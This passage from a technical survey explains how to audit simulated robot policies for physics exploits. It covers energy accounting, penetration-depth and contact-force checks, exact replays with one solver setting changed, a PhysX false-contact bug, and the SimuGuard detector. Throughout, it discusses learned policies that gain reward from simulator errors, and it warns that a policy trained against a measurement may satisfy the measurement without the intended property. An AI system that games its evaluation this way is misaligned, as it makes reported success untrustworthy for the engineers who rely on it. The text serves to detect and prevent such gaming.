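$$R = D - W_{\text{act}}.$$

The motors have to replace all the energy that friction and impacts remove. If their net work over the cycle is −2 joules, they absorb more energy than they supply, and the simulator is adding at least 2 joules to the robot per cycle.

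### Passive contacts, observers and energy tanks

Control engineers call a system passive if it can't give back more energy than it has received, apart from what it held at the start. For a contact that begins with nothing stored, the condition is

$$\sum W_c \le 0$$

at every moment, not only when the bodies separate. A rubber foot may absorb 5 joules on landing and return 4. If it returns 6, the contact is not passive.

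A passivity observer keeps a running sum of energy while a robot operates. It multiplies force by velocity at one connection, such as that between a controller and a joint, adds up the results over time, and reports when more energy has come out than went in. In a simulated rollout, the auditor can run one observer for every contact pair. This would be impractical on a real robot, which would need a force sensor at each contact.

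An energy tank uses the same sum to limit a controller. In Zanella and colleagues' version, the tank is a number in software that starts at a chosen energy budget. After each control step, the program subtracts the work the motors did, or adds it back if they were braking. When the tank is empty, the program sets the policy's torques to zero. A very large starting budget makes the tank pointless, so they propose estimating in simulation how much energy the task needs and filling the tank to about that level. If the tank then runs out early, the robot has departed from the expected behaviour.

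*Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (Zhang, Solak et al., 2025) adds a limit on how quickly energy can leave the tank, because releasing a large energy budget all at once can still be dangerous. In its experiments, a robot arm had to solve a maze by touch. A policy trained without energy limits completed the maze well in training but easily exceeded the limits when deployed.

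An energy tank is poor at detecting physics exploits in simulation because it tracks the work done by the motors, not by the contacts. If a foot gains energy from the floor, the motors do less work and the tank stays fuller. The tank could be more useful on hardware. If a policy relied on free energy in simulation, the simulated estimate of the energy it needs would be too low, and the real robot would empty its tank early. That would not prove an exploit, since ordinary modelling errors can also make the estimate too low. On a walking robot, an empty tank should raise an alarm rather than cut the torque, because cutting the torque would make the robot fall.

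### Published uses of the account

No published audit of a robot policy appears to report an energy residual. Zhou and colleagues come closest, but their detector compares an object's speed with the speeds that gravity and the robot could produce. They acknowledge that it does not measure the work done on the object, and they rely on human reviewers for the final judgment. *PhySA* reports motor work of 1,038 joules per episode for its humanoid policy, against 1,195 for a comparison policy, to show that the movement is efficient. It does not report the corresponding change in the robot's energy, so readers cannot tell from those figures whether the simulator added energy.

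Researchers have also used residuals to test learned models of motion. *Beyond Geometric Closure* (2026) defines one much like $R$ and applies it to models that predict motion from images. *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared the change in energy with the actuators' work in 10,000 imagined trajectories from each of two kinds of learned simulator. The kind with the equations of mechanics built into its structure had a much smaller error. An auditor who knows the masses could run the same test on a policy trained in a learned simulator.

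*Physics-Informed Policy Optimization via Analytic Dynamics Regularization* (Chandra, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) adds an energy residual to the training loss of a network that predicts the robot's accelerations and helps to guide the policy. The researchers say that this prevents the policy from exploiting integration errors. Their main results are better success rates, precision and learning speed, which are not direct evidence for that claim. The penalty also applies to the network's predictions, while the extra energy in an exploit comes from the simulator. It is therefore unknown how often energy accounting would catch a real exploit.

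### False alarms

Soft contacts cause the most predictable false alarms. When the 10-kilogram hopper lands at 1 metre per second, up to 5 joules can go into compressing the simulated surface and come back a few steps later. If the auditor's elastic energy term leaves out contacts, the account shows a sudden loss followed by a sudden gain. The two cancel if the energy changes are summed from before the hopper touches the surface until after it separates.

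A moving platform does work on whatever stands on it. A lift that rises at 0.5 metres per second under the hopper supplies 49 joules every second, which looks like free energy unless the auditor includes it in $W_{\text{ext}}$.

Leaving rotor inertia out of the energy calculation causes a subtler error. In Singh's model of ANYmal D, each rotor adds 0.02 kg m² to its joint, so a joint turning at 10 radians per second holds 1 joule in its rotor. If all twelve joints slow from that speed to rest as the robot pushes off, up to 12 joules can flow from the rotors into the body. An auditor who left the rotors out would see the body gain energy with no apparent source.

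Engines also correct small errors by moving bodies directly, for example to close a gap in a joint or lift a foot out of the floor. Raising the 57-kilogram ANYmal by 1 millimetre this way adds 0.56 joules without any force doing work. One correction at the start of a rollout is harmless, but the alarm is correct if corrections happen at every step and move the robot forward, as they did with the vibrating soft robots.

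Logging errors can also cause energy discrepancies. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael found that the standard Reacher environment builds part of its observation from outdated body positions. If an auditor's log had the same fault, with a 4-millisecond timestep, the recorded height of a body rising at 2 metres per second would be 8 millimetres too low. For a 10-kilogram body, this would understate potential energy by about 0.8 joules.

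### Exploits that leave no residual

Some exploits create no energy. A body that slips through a wall may have the same energy on both sides. An object stuck to an open gripper gets its energy from the motors of the arm that carries it. A false force on something that doesn't move does no work. *Beyond Geometric Closure* notes that power is zero at rest even when the forces don't balance, so its tests include a separate check on forces.

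The auditor also can't detect too little friction loss using the engine's own dissipation figure. The engine removes too little energy and logs that same amount, so the account balances. The auditor can instead calculate the energy that friction should have removed at each sliding contact, $\mu\lambda_N\|c_T\|h$ per step, using a friction coefficient measured on the real surfaces. Chandra and colleagues use a term of this form in their training loss for pushing tasks. If a foot presses with 50 newtons and slides at 0.5 metres per second, an engine with an effective coefficient of 0.4 instead of the real 0.6 leaves the robot with 5 extra joules every second.

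A numerical loss in one part of the movement can cancel a gain in another. The hopper that leaves the ground at 2 metres per second loses about 0.8 joules to integration error before it lands. If a faulty contact added 0.7 joules at each landing, the total for the cycle would still be slightly negative, but separate sums for flight and stance would reveal the gain. In an engine designed to produce low-energy outcomes, such as Havok, the loss and the gain may occur within the same contact, in which case no time window can separate them.

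The energy account doesn't detect simulated motors that are stronger than the real ones. If a simulated knee delivers 300 watts and the real motor can deliver only 100, $W_{\text{act}}$ includes the extra work at its correct value and the residual is zero. Box surfing would also go undetected, because the agent's impossible force on its own body counts as actuator work.

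## Measuring penetration depth and contact forces

An energy check can miss a body that slips through a wall, although the body usually has to overlap the wall on the way. It can also miss a landing hard enough to break a real robot's ankle. To find such cases, an auditor reads the contact log for how far bodies overlap and how hard they push on each other.

### What the engine reports

A typical contact record, as described in MuJoCo's documentation, contains a point, a normal direction (perpendicular to the surfaces) and a signed distance. The distance is positive when the surfaces are apart, zero when they touch and negative when they overlap, so the penetration depth is the absolute value of a negative distance. The point lies halfway between the two surfaces, although its position may be approximate for meshes.

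MuJoCo's contact list can include contacts that exert no force. Each shape has a margin and a gap. The engine lists a contact when the distance between two shapes falls below margin plus gap, but applies a force only when it falls below the margin. An auditor who counts list entries will therefore count near misses as touches. If the margin is positive, the engine applies force before the surfaces meet, so the log shows a force at zero depth.

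Some simulators need extra work to produce this record. When Newton uses MuJoCo as its solver, it doesn't copy the contacts back automatically, so the user has to call `update_contacts()` to get contact points and forces, according to Newton's guide. Abuelsamen notes that Isaac Lab's contact sensor gives force, duration and an average contact point, but no depth. With that sensor, the auditor has to compute the overlap from the bodies' poses and meshes.

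*ComFree-Sim* (Borse, Xie and colleagues, 2026) treats the contact force as an average over one physics step, so multiplying it by the step length gives the impulse. An auditor should log both the force and the impulse.

Three numbers per pair of bodies are enough to track penetration depth: the greatest depth so far, the longest continuous time the depth has stayed above a chosen limit, and the depth as a share of the thinner body's thickness. All three are updated at every physics step. Thickness matters because a 2-millimetre overlap is 4% of a 5-centimetre cube but two thirds of a 3-millimetre plate.

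### Telling one overlap from another

Most overlaps in a log are harmless. Their shape over time helps to separate them from the ones that matter:

| Overlap | What the log shows | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Resting | A steady depth that follows the load | Compare it with the depth expected from the contact stiffness |
| Impact | A spike at touchdown that soon fades | Shorten the physics step |
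| Passage through a thin object | Growing depth, then a normal that flips to the far side | Check which side the body was on before and after |
| False overlap | Depth or force where the visible surfaces are apart | Recompute the depth from the original meshes |

The size of an impact spike is easy to estimate. Abuelsamen explains that when an engine prevents overlap by correcting velocities, any approach speed left after the correction produces an overlap of about that speed times the step length. A hand still approaching at 1 metre per second after the correction sinks in by about 5 millimetres during a 5-millisecond step.

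A fast body that passes through a thin plate between collision checks leaves no contact in the log. The auditor can detect this by drawing a line between the body's positions at successive steps and testing whether the line crosses the plate.

Faulty collision detection can cause false overlaps, as with the can that PhysX threw out of its basket. Simplified shapes can also cause them, as when a fingertip presses on the filled-in opening of a mug.

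The collision shape can also change how far real contacts penetrate. *Debugging a new RL manipulation environment* (Frizza, 2026) describes training a simulated arm to lift a cube in MuJoCo. The gripper's fingers, modelled as detailed meshes, sank far into the cube. Frizza made the contacts very stiff to prevent this, but the gripper then squeezed the cube against the robot's base until the cube shot out at high speed. Replacing the finger meshes with boxes reduced the penetration under the same contact settings, and Frizza could then return the stiffness to its default. This is only one engineer's account, but it is a good reason to check penetration depth and contact force together, since a setting that improves one can make the other much worse.

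### How deep a resting contact should be

In the simplest soft contact, a spring of stiffness $K$ holds the bodies apart. A load $F$ compresses it by

$$r = \frac{F}{K} = F \times \text{compliance},$$

where compliance is $1/K$. With a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, a 1-kilogram box sinks by 0.1 millimetres and a 10-kilogram box by 1 millimetre.

MuJoCo behaves differently because it specifies the acceleration of a contact instead of its force. For a single contact its rule is

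$$a_1 + d\,(b\,v + k\,r) = (1-d)\,a_0 .$$

Here $r$ is the depth, $v$ is the speed at which it grows, and $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the accelerations into the surface without and with the contact force. The impedance $d$, between 0 and 1, sets how strictly the engine enforces the contact, and $b$ and $k$ are damping and stiffness. At rest $v$ and $a_1$ are zero, which leaves $r = (1-d)\,a_0/(d\,k)$. When $d$ is constant, MuJoCo sets $k = 1/(d\,T^2\zeta^2)$, where $T$ is the contact's time constant and $\zeta$ its damping ratio. Substituting this gives the formula in the documentation:

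$$r = a_0\,(1-d)\,T^2\zeta^2 .$$

For an object resting under gravity, $a_0$ is 9.81 metres per second squared whatever the object's mass, so the penetration depth doesn't depend on mass either. With the default $T$ of 0.02 seconds, a $\zeta$ of 1 and an impedance between 0.9 and 0.95, the depth is 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres for both a coin and a car. Genesis' *Rigid constraint model* describes a similar scaling by inertia, intended to make light and heavy bodies respond consistently.

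The mass cancels only when gravity supplies the load. MuJoCo in effect gives a light object a softer contact, so any other force pushes it in further than it would a heavy one. If something presses down on a 100-gram cube with 5 newtons, the total load is about six times the cube's weight, and at an impedance of 0.95 the depth rises from 0.2 to 1.2 millimetres. The same push on a 10-kilogram box increases the depth by only 5%. A robot hand that squeezes a light object may therefore sink visibly into it even when the policy isn't exploiting the physics.

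A depth threshold has to be set according to the chosen stiffness. Doubling $T$ makes every resting contact four times as deep, so a fixed limit of 1 millimetre could pass a resting box at the default setting and flag the same box at the softer one. The value of $T$ in the file may also differ from the one in use, because MuJoCo by default keeps $T$ at twice the physics step or more. If the file sets $T$ to 4 milliseconds and the step is 5, the engine uses 10, and contacts are about six times deeper than they would be at the file's value.

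The auditor should calculate the expected depth under the largest load the task legitimately needs, check it against a control policy, and set the alarm at a few times that depth. The formula covers only one contact, so the auditor has to measure the depth for a box resting on four corners. Measuring the scene before any policy runs also helps. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (Pham, 2026) uses penetration depth this way, as one of several stability tests for simulated objects with joints. In one comparison of methods for refining such objects, only a toilet and a stapler had any overlap.

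A low limit on penetration depth would be wrong for a simulated touch sensor that deliberately uses overlap as its signal. Abuelsamen describes one such sensor, Tactile Genesis, which registers a touch when the depth exceeds 0.5 millimetres and ends it when the depth falls below 0.2 millimetres.

### Why peak force misleads

Suppose a 30-kilogram robot lands at 1 metre per second and stops without bouncing. Ignoring its weight for the moment, the floor has to deliver an impulse of

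$$J = m\,\Delta v = 30 \times 1 = 30\ \text{N·s}.$$

If a rigid contact stops the robot within one physics step, the logged force is the impulse divided by the step length, $J/h$. For the same landing, the logged force is 6,000 newtons with a 5-millisecond step and 30,000 newtons with a 1-millisecond step. The landing would therefore pass a 10,000-newton limit at the longer step and fail it at the shorter one.

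The impulse is 30 newton-seconds at either step size, so it is the better quantity to test. The auditor can also average the force over a fixed window $W$:

$$\bar F = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{\text{steps in } W} f\,h .$$

Averaged over 20 milliseconds, the contact force is 1,500 newtons in both simulations. The auditor slides this window along the rollout and keeps the largest average. Impulse should also be measured over a limited window, because a 30-kilogram robot standing still accumulates 294 newton-seconds every second.

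It is best to add the forces at all contact points between two bodies as vectors, then take the magnitude of the total. Some solvers leave jamming forces between the corners of a resting box, and these cancel in the vector sum. Adding the magnitudes instead would make the load look heavier than it is.

Dividing the landing force by the robot's weight makes it easier to judge. The robot weighs 294 newtons, so the force averages about five times its weight over 20 milliseconds. A control policy that works on hardware is a useful reference. If its landing force is two or three times the robot's weight and the new policy's is eight times, the new policy needs a closer look even if nothing in the simulator is wrong.

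Structural ratings need one more step, because a real part responds to the peak force, which depends on how much the foot and leg give. If they act like a spring of stiffness $K$, the peak is roughly

$$F_{\text{peak}} = v\sqrt{K m}.$$

With a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, the landing force peaks at about 1,700 newtons after 27 milliseconds. A window of about 20 milliseconds is therefore reasonable for this foot, and a harder foot needs a shorter one. If the force acts 10 centimetres from the ankle's axis, the torque on the ankle is about 170 newton metres, which the auditor can compare with the gearbox's rating for brief loads. The bearings also carry the force that pushes across the joint, which the torque doesn't include.

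### What published work measures

Penetration should matter most for robot hands, but Abuelsamen's October 2026 survey found almost no useful measurements of it. Of 113 papers that train or test a method for dexterous manipulation, none reported how far the hand sank into the object in the physics simulation that ran the policy. Papers that do report a depth usually measure it in a reference pose or motion, before any policy has tried to follow it.

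The closest exception is D-Grasp. It reports zero penetration inside its simulator, which uses simplified meshes. It then takes one frame of the policy's motion and measures the overlap again on the original, detailed meshes with no physics running. D-Grasp also gives a good reason to measure depth during the rollout. A reference grasp with deep overlap can raise the success rate, because the object gets caught inside the hand's mesh and cannot fall out. A policy that learned to produce such overlap would be exploiting the simulator's physics while achieving a high success rate.

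Scoring can count an episode as a success even when objects pass through each other. In a simulated handover task by Frau-Alfaro and others, a hand controlled by a learned policy takes an object from a second hand that holds still. The reported 94% success rate on one object includes episodes in which the simulator failed to resolve the collisions and the object passed through the second hand.

Abuelsamen rechecked the survey's penetration entries against the sources, so the finding is probably sound for these papers. But the original search missed D-Grasp, which was added three weeks after the cutoff, and there may be other exceptions.

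The survey proposes a protocol for filling the gap:

1. Run 100 simulated rollouts.
2. For each, measure the maximum and mean depth between hand and object on a dense sample of surface points, and the share of frames with more than 2 millimetres of overlap.
3. Use measuring code that played no part in the reward or in ending episodes.
4. Report an interval over the rollouts, the density of the sample, the threshold and the solver's settings for pushing bodies apart, and show at least one rendered rollout.

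Nobody has run this test yet. Its 2-millimetre threshold comes from an earlier method, and Abuelsamen admits that it is a simulator convention with no physical basis. Recorded human grasps in the GRAB dataset average 3.25 millimetres of overlap under the same kind of measurement, so errors in fitting the hand and object models could make real grasps fail the test. To find exploits, the auditor should also count physics steps rather than frames.

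### Why published depths do not compare

Borse and colleagues do report depths from running physics, though with no robot involved. They stacked five layers of 25 simple objects, each about 5 centimetres across, and dropped them onto a flat box. They recorded the depth of every detected contact for 1,000 steps of 2 milliseconds, once with the solver of MuJoCo Warp and several times with their own:

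| Solver | Stiffness setting | Damping setting | Depth, mean ± standard deviation (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo Warp | – | – | 1.7 ± 4.9 |
| ComFree-Sim | 0.1 | 0.001 | 3.9 ± 6.9 |
| ComFree-Sim | 0.3 | 0.001 | 1.6 ± 3.3 |
| ComFree-Sim | 0.5 | 0.001 | 1.0 ± 2.1 |
| ComFree-Sim | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.9 ± 1.5 |

The comparison is fair in that both solvers used the same collision detection and time integration. But ComFree-Sim's average varies by a factor of four with its own settings, so the test can't rank the two engines in general. Borse and colleagues write that depth increases with the stiffness setting, but their numbers show it decreasing, as expected with a stiffer contact. The standard deviations are larger than the means, so a minority of contacts must be much deeper than average, and an auditor who logged only the mean would miss them.

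These depths are also a poor guide to the depths in other people's simulations. Howell and colleagues measured penetration at the feet of a falling humanoid, and the published figures for Drake are calculated bounds for a single point mass at rest. The loads, masses and type of motion all differ. None of these cases involves a fingertip pressing on a grasped object.

The same grasps can give very different results in different simulations. BimanGrasp, a method that designs two-handed grasps, rejects any with more than 1.5 millimetres of total overlap and reports 54% success in Isaac Gym. When the developers of another method reran those grasps in MuJoCo with less friction, success fell by half and penetration depth exceeded a centimetre. For a useful comparison, an auditor would therefore run both policies in the same engine with identical settings.

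### Training against overlap

Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, used penetration depth during training to keep a policy from exploiting it. A simulated robot arm learned to push pegs into holes with a clearance of 0.5 to 0.6 millimetres, so an overlap of 1 millimetre is more than the whole clearance. The method works like this:

1. Sample 1,000 points on and inside the peg.
2. Find which of them lie inside the material around the hole, and how deep.
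3. Take the greatest depth, $d_{\max}$.
4. If it is over 1 millimetre, leave the episode's return (its total reward) out of the policy update.
5. Otherwise multiply the return by $1 - \tanh(d_{\max}/\epsilon_d)$, where $\epsilon_d$ sets how quickly the reward falls with depth.

Tang and colleagues trained policies with both the cut-off and the weighting, with either one alone, and with neither. They tested each version in simulation with five random seeds and 1,000 trials per seed. To separate insertions that used overlap from those that didn't, they counted successes under several depth limits, from 0.5 millimetres to no limit. The version with both succeeded in 84.9 to 87.6% of trials, depending on the limit. The other three succeeded in at most 40% of trials, both under the strictest limit and with no limit.

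This is strong evidence that the method helped the policy learn, but weaker evidence that it stopped an exploit. The policy trained with neither measure did not have a high success rate even with no depth limit, as it should have if it had found a reliable way to push pegs through the walls. The strictest limit was also about as large as the clearance, so some pegs that passed it could still jam in reality. The complete system later achieved success rates of 83 to 99% on a real robot, over 600 trials, which is more reassuring. But that system included other improvements, and the four-way comparison took place only in simulation.

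Abuelsamen argues that a quantity a policy optimises cannot also be used to judge it, because the policy learns to satisfy the measurement and may not have the property behind it. This seems right for a low $d_{\max}$, which is expected after training that selected for it and is little evidence about other ways of cheating. A high $d_{\max}$ is still informative because it shows that training failed to remove the overlap.

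Tang and colleagues describe checking the overlap each episode, while their distance-based reward runs at every timestep. A single check would miss a peg that cut through the rim of the hole earlier in the episode, so the auditor should measure depth at every physics step. Sampling points on the hole's surface as well would catch a thin edge that fits between the sampled points of the peg. These changes close particular loopholes, but the new measurement is still closely related to the one used in training, so a low penetration depth for a policy trained this way should count for less than a clean energy account or a pass in a held-out engine.

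### Exploits with normal readings

Friction can be unrealistic even when the penetration depth is ordinary. Besides changing the gripper's shape, Frizza raised MuJoCo's impratio setting to 30, which made the cube slip less. This setting hardens friction without hardening the contact in the normal direction, so the depth alone would show almost no sign of the change. The auditor can divide the sideways force by the normal force at each contact. A ratio above the measured friction coefficient means there is too much grip, but a ratio below it doesn't prove that the friction is right.

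Simplified collision shapes can hide overlap that is obvious on screen. If a finger's collision shape is thinner than the visible finger, the engine may record no penetration while the finger is a centimetre inside a cup. Recomputing depth from the detailed meshes reveals this overlap, as well as overlap between bodies whose collisions are switched off, which leaves no contact in the log. For example, the released code of PianoMime, a piano-playing policy for two simulated hands, has a setting that lets the hands pass through each other.

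Soft contact in a simulator can understate the force of a dangerous impact. If the simulated floor takes 20 milliseconds to stop the 30-kilogram robot, the force averages 1,500 newtons. If the floor acts like a spring, the force peaks at about 2,400 newtons, and a finer physics step or shorter measurement window won't show a higher peak. A hard metal foot on concrete might stop in 2 milliseconds, with an average force of 15,000 newtons. The impulse is the same in both cases, so the auditor can estimate the real average force by dividing the simulated impulse by a stopping time measured on the actual foot and floor.

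## Replaying a flagged episode with one solver setting changed

An auditor needs more than a deep overlap or a hard impact in the contact log to show that the engine made an error and that the error decided the episode. Replaying the episode exactly, with one solver setting changed just before the suspicious contact, tests both. Zhou and colleagues ran such replays with their auditing tool, SimuGuard, on LingBot-VA, which predicts future video frames along with its actions, and HyVLA, which turns camera images and a written instruction into actions. Most of their experiments use RoboTwin, which runs PhysX inside the SAPIEN simulator.

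### Finding suspicious motion

SimuGuard selects events in three stages, with the same thresholds for every task:

1. Find motion that starts at a contact. The object touched another body within the last 40 milliseconds, moves faster than 0.5 metres per second, and changes velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second within one 4-millisecond step. Over the next 240 milliseconds it must travel at least 4 centimetres, and either fly free for 16 milliseconds or stay in violent contact with its container.
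2. Remove motion that gravity explains. SimuGuard compares the object's peak speed in the next 0.1 seconds with the free-fall speed $\sqrt{2g\,\Delta z}$, where $\Delta z$ is the height it dropped before the peak. The event stays only if the ratio is above 1.5.
3. Remove motion that the robot transmits through another body. If the robot pushes a basket, the bread inside moves too. SimuGuard looks for bodies that touched both the object and the robot in the previous 40 milliseconds, and drops the event if the object's peak speed is less than 1.5 times that of the fastest one.

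Gravity changes an object's velocity by 0.04 metres per second in one step, so reaching the 0.35 threshold requires about nine times the acceleration of gravity. The gravity filter is still necessary, because a dropped object also changes speed sharply when it hits something. On a task where the robot puts bottles in a bin, the filter removed all 20 flagged drops. On 60 episodes from six other tasks, it raised SimuGuard's agreement with human labels from 39 to 58.

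These thresholds can miss some exploits. An object that falls 20 centimetres reaches 2 metres per second, so a simulator error could raise its speed to almost 3 metres per second, more than doubling its kinetic energy, without triggering a flag. An exploit that slides an object at 0.4 metres per second never becomes a candidate. SimuGuard also tracks the objects named in a task specification, so someone auditing a walking policy would have to adapt it to track the robot's body.

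### Replaying the episode exactly

Changing a setting is informative only if an unchanged replay gives the original result. SimuGuard rebuilds the scene from its seed, the number that fixes the simulator's random choices, and applies the recorded motor commands from the first physics step. The unchanged replay then matches the recording bit for bit.

Loading a saved state from just before the event doesn't work in PhysX once bodies touch, although it would be much faster. The engine carries internal contact data from one step to the next, and NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations* explains that a saved state can't include it. NVIDIA advises restarting from the beginning. When Zhou and colleagues restored states during contact in SAPIEN, the trajectories drifted from the originals by millimetres to centimetres. In the can episode, the false contact depended on data that PhysX had stored five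 steps earlier. Restoring a state could have removed that contact, and the auditor might then have wrongly attributed its disappearance to the changed setting.

Reusing the old scene can also break the replay. According to a reply in the developer-forum thread *Sims are no longer deterministic when multi-threading is enabled and rigidbodies overlap*, the application has to destroy everything and recreate it in the same order. PhysX recycles internal structures, which can change the order in which it processes contacts.

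An episode's outcome depends partly on code and values outside the physics. RoboTwin's success check uses the gripper opening that the policy commanded. When the replay restored this value, all 12 failed bowl-stacking episodes gave their recorded outcome, but only 7 did when it was not restored. LIBERO's code changes the solver's starting guess between steps. All 400 episodes replayed exactly when those changes were recorded, but none of the 33 replayed without them did.

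### Changing one setting

In a controlled rerun, the recorded commands stay fixed and one setting changes 0.1 seconds before the first artifact. SimuGuard verifies that the replay is identical to the recording up to that change. Zhou and colleagues also tried changing settings from the first step, but those replays diverged from the recording at early contacts. Some of these changes even turned the two can-task failures that contained no artifact into successes, so the replays couldn't show what caused a failure.

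LingBot-VA failed 21 episodes of the can task that contained an artifact. These are the results of switching one setting late:

| Change | Failures that succeed on replay | Median peak speed of the can |
|---|---|---|
| Depenetration velocity limited to 1 m/s | 18 of 21 | 1.39 m/s |
| Can mass 100 g instead of 10 g | 14 of 21 | 3.72 m/s |
| Solver iterations 32 and 8 instead of 10 and 1 | 12 of 21 | 11.20 m/s |
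| Contact offset 1 mm instead of 10 mm | 19 of 21 | 0.91 m/s |

The speed data also include 16 successful episodes with an artifact. The median peak speed in the original recordings of all 37 episodes was 7.89 metres per second. The contact offset is the distance within which PhysX checks two shapes for contact.

The number of rescued failures alone is a poor guide to the cause. More solver iterations rescued over half of the failures even though they made the can fly faster. Any change in settings alters the can's flight, so it may land in the basket by chance. The can's speed is a much better guide, because only the depenetration limit and the smaller offset kept it slow.

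The faster ejections were predictable because extra iterations make the solver enforce a false separation more fully. NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* recommends a depenetration limit for overlapping objects that explode, and says more velocity iterations may remove some of the added energy. Zhou and colleagues raised both position and velocity iterations (paired in that order in the table), and the position iterations probably had the larger effect.

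The guide also warns that drastically shortening the timestep of a running simulation can cause the same explosions. Removing a 20-millimetre overlap in one step requires a speed of 5 metres per second with a 4-millisecond step and 20 metres per second with a 1-millisecond step. A shorter timestep can therefore make this error look worse, which an auditor should remember when a policy fails a timestep test.

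### The can in the basket

When the 10-gram can jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, it gained

$$\tfrac12 \times 0.01 \times (22^2 - 0.2^2) \approx 2.4 \text{ joules}$$

in one step. PhysX had reported the can 27.5 millimetres deep in a small piece of the basket wall. At the start of that step the two pieces were 21 millimetres apart. Over all 99 artifacts on this task, the median reported overlap was 21.5 millimetres, although the can moved less than 1 millimetre during the step. It can't have moved that far into the wall, so the contact was false.

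PhysX represents the can and the basket as groups of convex pieces, and the error starts when it measures the distance between two of them:

1. An algorithm called GJK searches for the closest points of the two pieces. It builds triangles from differences between their corner positions and moves towards the shortest distance.
2. A triangle with almost no area makes the arithmetic unreliable, so PhysX discards it. Version 5.3.1, which RoboTwin uses, discards any triangle with edges $ab$ and $ac$ for which $|ab \times ac|^2 \le 2^{-23}$, with lengths in metres.
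3. This threshold is fixed, whatever the size of the objects. A right triangle with two 1.8-centimetre sides gives $(0.018^2)^2 \approx 1.05 \times 10^{-7}$, just under the limit of $1.19 \times 10^{-7}$. PhysX throws away a perfectly good triangle.
4. The search stops early with points that aren't the closest, and the code skips the test that would have found the pieces too far apart to touch.
5. The next routine chooses a face on the wrong side of the thin wall. It reports the gap plus the thickness of the wall piece as penetration depth, and the solver pushes the can out.

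Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation by running PhysX's contact code outside the simulator on recorded positions. The code reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced. PhysX 5.4.0 lowers the threshold to $2^{-46}$, so the sides of the same right triangle would have to be shorter than about 0.35 millimetres to fall below it. With the lower threshold, none of the 20 false contacts appeared, and four real ones kept their depth. Because nothing else changed, this is much stronger evidence than the rescued episodes.

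They then changed the constant in a copy of SAPIEN's physics library and ran new closed-loop rollouts on RoboTwin's five tasks with thin-walled containers. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes, compared with 89 in the released engine, and the number of episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to 0. Of the 83 seeds scored in both runs, 8 succeeded only in the repaired engine and 2 only in the released one, which could be chance (exact McNemar test, p ≈ 0.11). HyVLA's larger sample is more convincing, with successes rising from 269 to 290 of 300 and episodes with an artifact falling from 40 to 1. The repair doesn't seem to make tasks easier in general, since LingBot-VA succeeded in 719 of 780 episodes on 39 other tasks, compared with 721 before.

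The repair removes only this false contact. RoboDojo, another benchmark on PhysX, runs its collision detection on a graphics processor. PhysX reported a similar false contact there when a tube tipped over the edge of a rack, but the faulty threshold was not the cause. PhysX can also push objects apart violently when they really do overlap. In a test with no robot, a heavy cube landed on a light one, and the light cube shot away at 63 metres per second, with or without the repair.

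### The same overlap in PhysX and MuJoCo

Zhou and colleagues ran a stress test to separate how an engine removes an overlap from how it detects one. They placed the can at 300 resting positions in the basket, most with a real overlap, and simulated half a second in each engine. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 metre per second and moved at least 4 centimetres.

| Engine and setting | Thrown | Median exit speed | Median distance |
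|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 155 cm |
| PhysX, can mass 100 g | 90% | 6.86 m/s | 73 cm |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 200 cm |
| PhysX, depenetration limit 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 10 cm |
| PhysX, depenetration limit 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 3.7 cm |
| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 ms | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 2.8 cm |
| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 3.8 cm |

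With RoboTwin's settings, PhysX separated overlaps under 10 millimetres at a median speed of 0.13 metres per second, and deeper ones at 9.4 metres per second. The difference between the engines also depends heavily on their settings, since MuJoCo with a shorter time constant threw the can in 42% of positions.

MuJoCo can report false contacts too. In one LIBERO episode, it reported that a mug had penetrated a microwave plate by 243 millimetres, while its own distance function gave 1.4 millimetres. The mug left the gripper at 1.57 metres per second and the episode failed. Artifacts were rare in MuJoCo, appearing in 2 of 400 LIBERO episodes and 5 of 300 RoboCasa episodes.

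In 650 of the 2,000 stored starting states in the LIBERO benchmark, objects lie up to 38 millimetres inside the floor or table. MuJoCo pushes them out at up to 1.83 metres per second, but they come to rest before the policy acts. The π0.5 policy succeeded in 96.2% of the episodes that began this way and 94.8% of the others, so the overlap made little difference to the score.

### How far to trust the flags

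SimuGuard was accurate on the can task. Five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips physically implausible, and none of 20 difficult clips that had no confirmed event. On other benchmarks, most flags were false. A reviewer checked 100 flagged episodes each from RoboLab and RoboDojo, and the estimated share of real artifacts was 26% for RoboLab and 30% for RoboDojo.

The false alarms had recognisable causes. On RoboLab, a sliding shelf rack and fruit that starts inside its plate accounted for 39 checked flags, of which one was a real artifact. On RoboDojo, 8 of 62 contacts shallower than 3 millimetres were real artifacts, compared with 24 of 38 deeper ones. Keeping only the deeper contacts would raise the share of real artifacts to 65% and retain 71% of the real artifacts.

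A threshold on penetration depth alone, set to flag the same share of RoboLab episodes as SimuGuard, found an estimated 34% of the artifacts, while SimuGuard found 84%.

The reviewer also watched 200 unflagged episodes, 100 from each benchmark, and found one missed artifact. Even a rate of one miss per hundred would mean about 40 missed artifacts among the roughly 4,000 unflagged RoboLab episodes.

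The missed artifact was a remote control stuck to an open gripper. Zhou and colleagues wrote a separate rule for such cases. It flags an episode if, half a second after the gripper opens, the object touches only the fingers and moves at least 10 centimetres with them within 2 seconds. The rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes. In 10 of the 20 clips they checked, the object did stick to the gripper or pass through it. Only 5 of the 179 episodes succeeded, so the sticking does not seem to have helped the policies. Its cause is still unknown.

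### Four ways to correct a score

Once an auditor knows which episodes contain an artifact, there are several ways to score them. Zhou and colleagues compared four on the five container tasks:

| Score | Treatment of flagged episodes | Assumption | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | Count them as recorded | Every ejection is the policy's fault | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Replay | Replay the recorded actions with the ejection slowed | The policy would have chosen the same actions without the ejection | 87.3% | 91.0% |
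| Exclusion | Leave them out | They are as hard as the other episodes | 98.0% | 95.6% |
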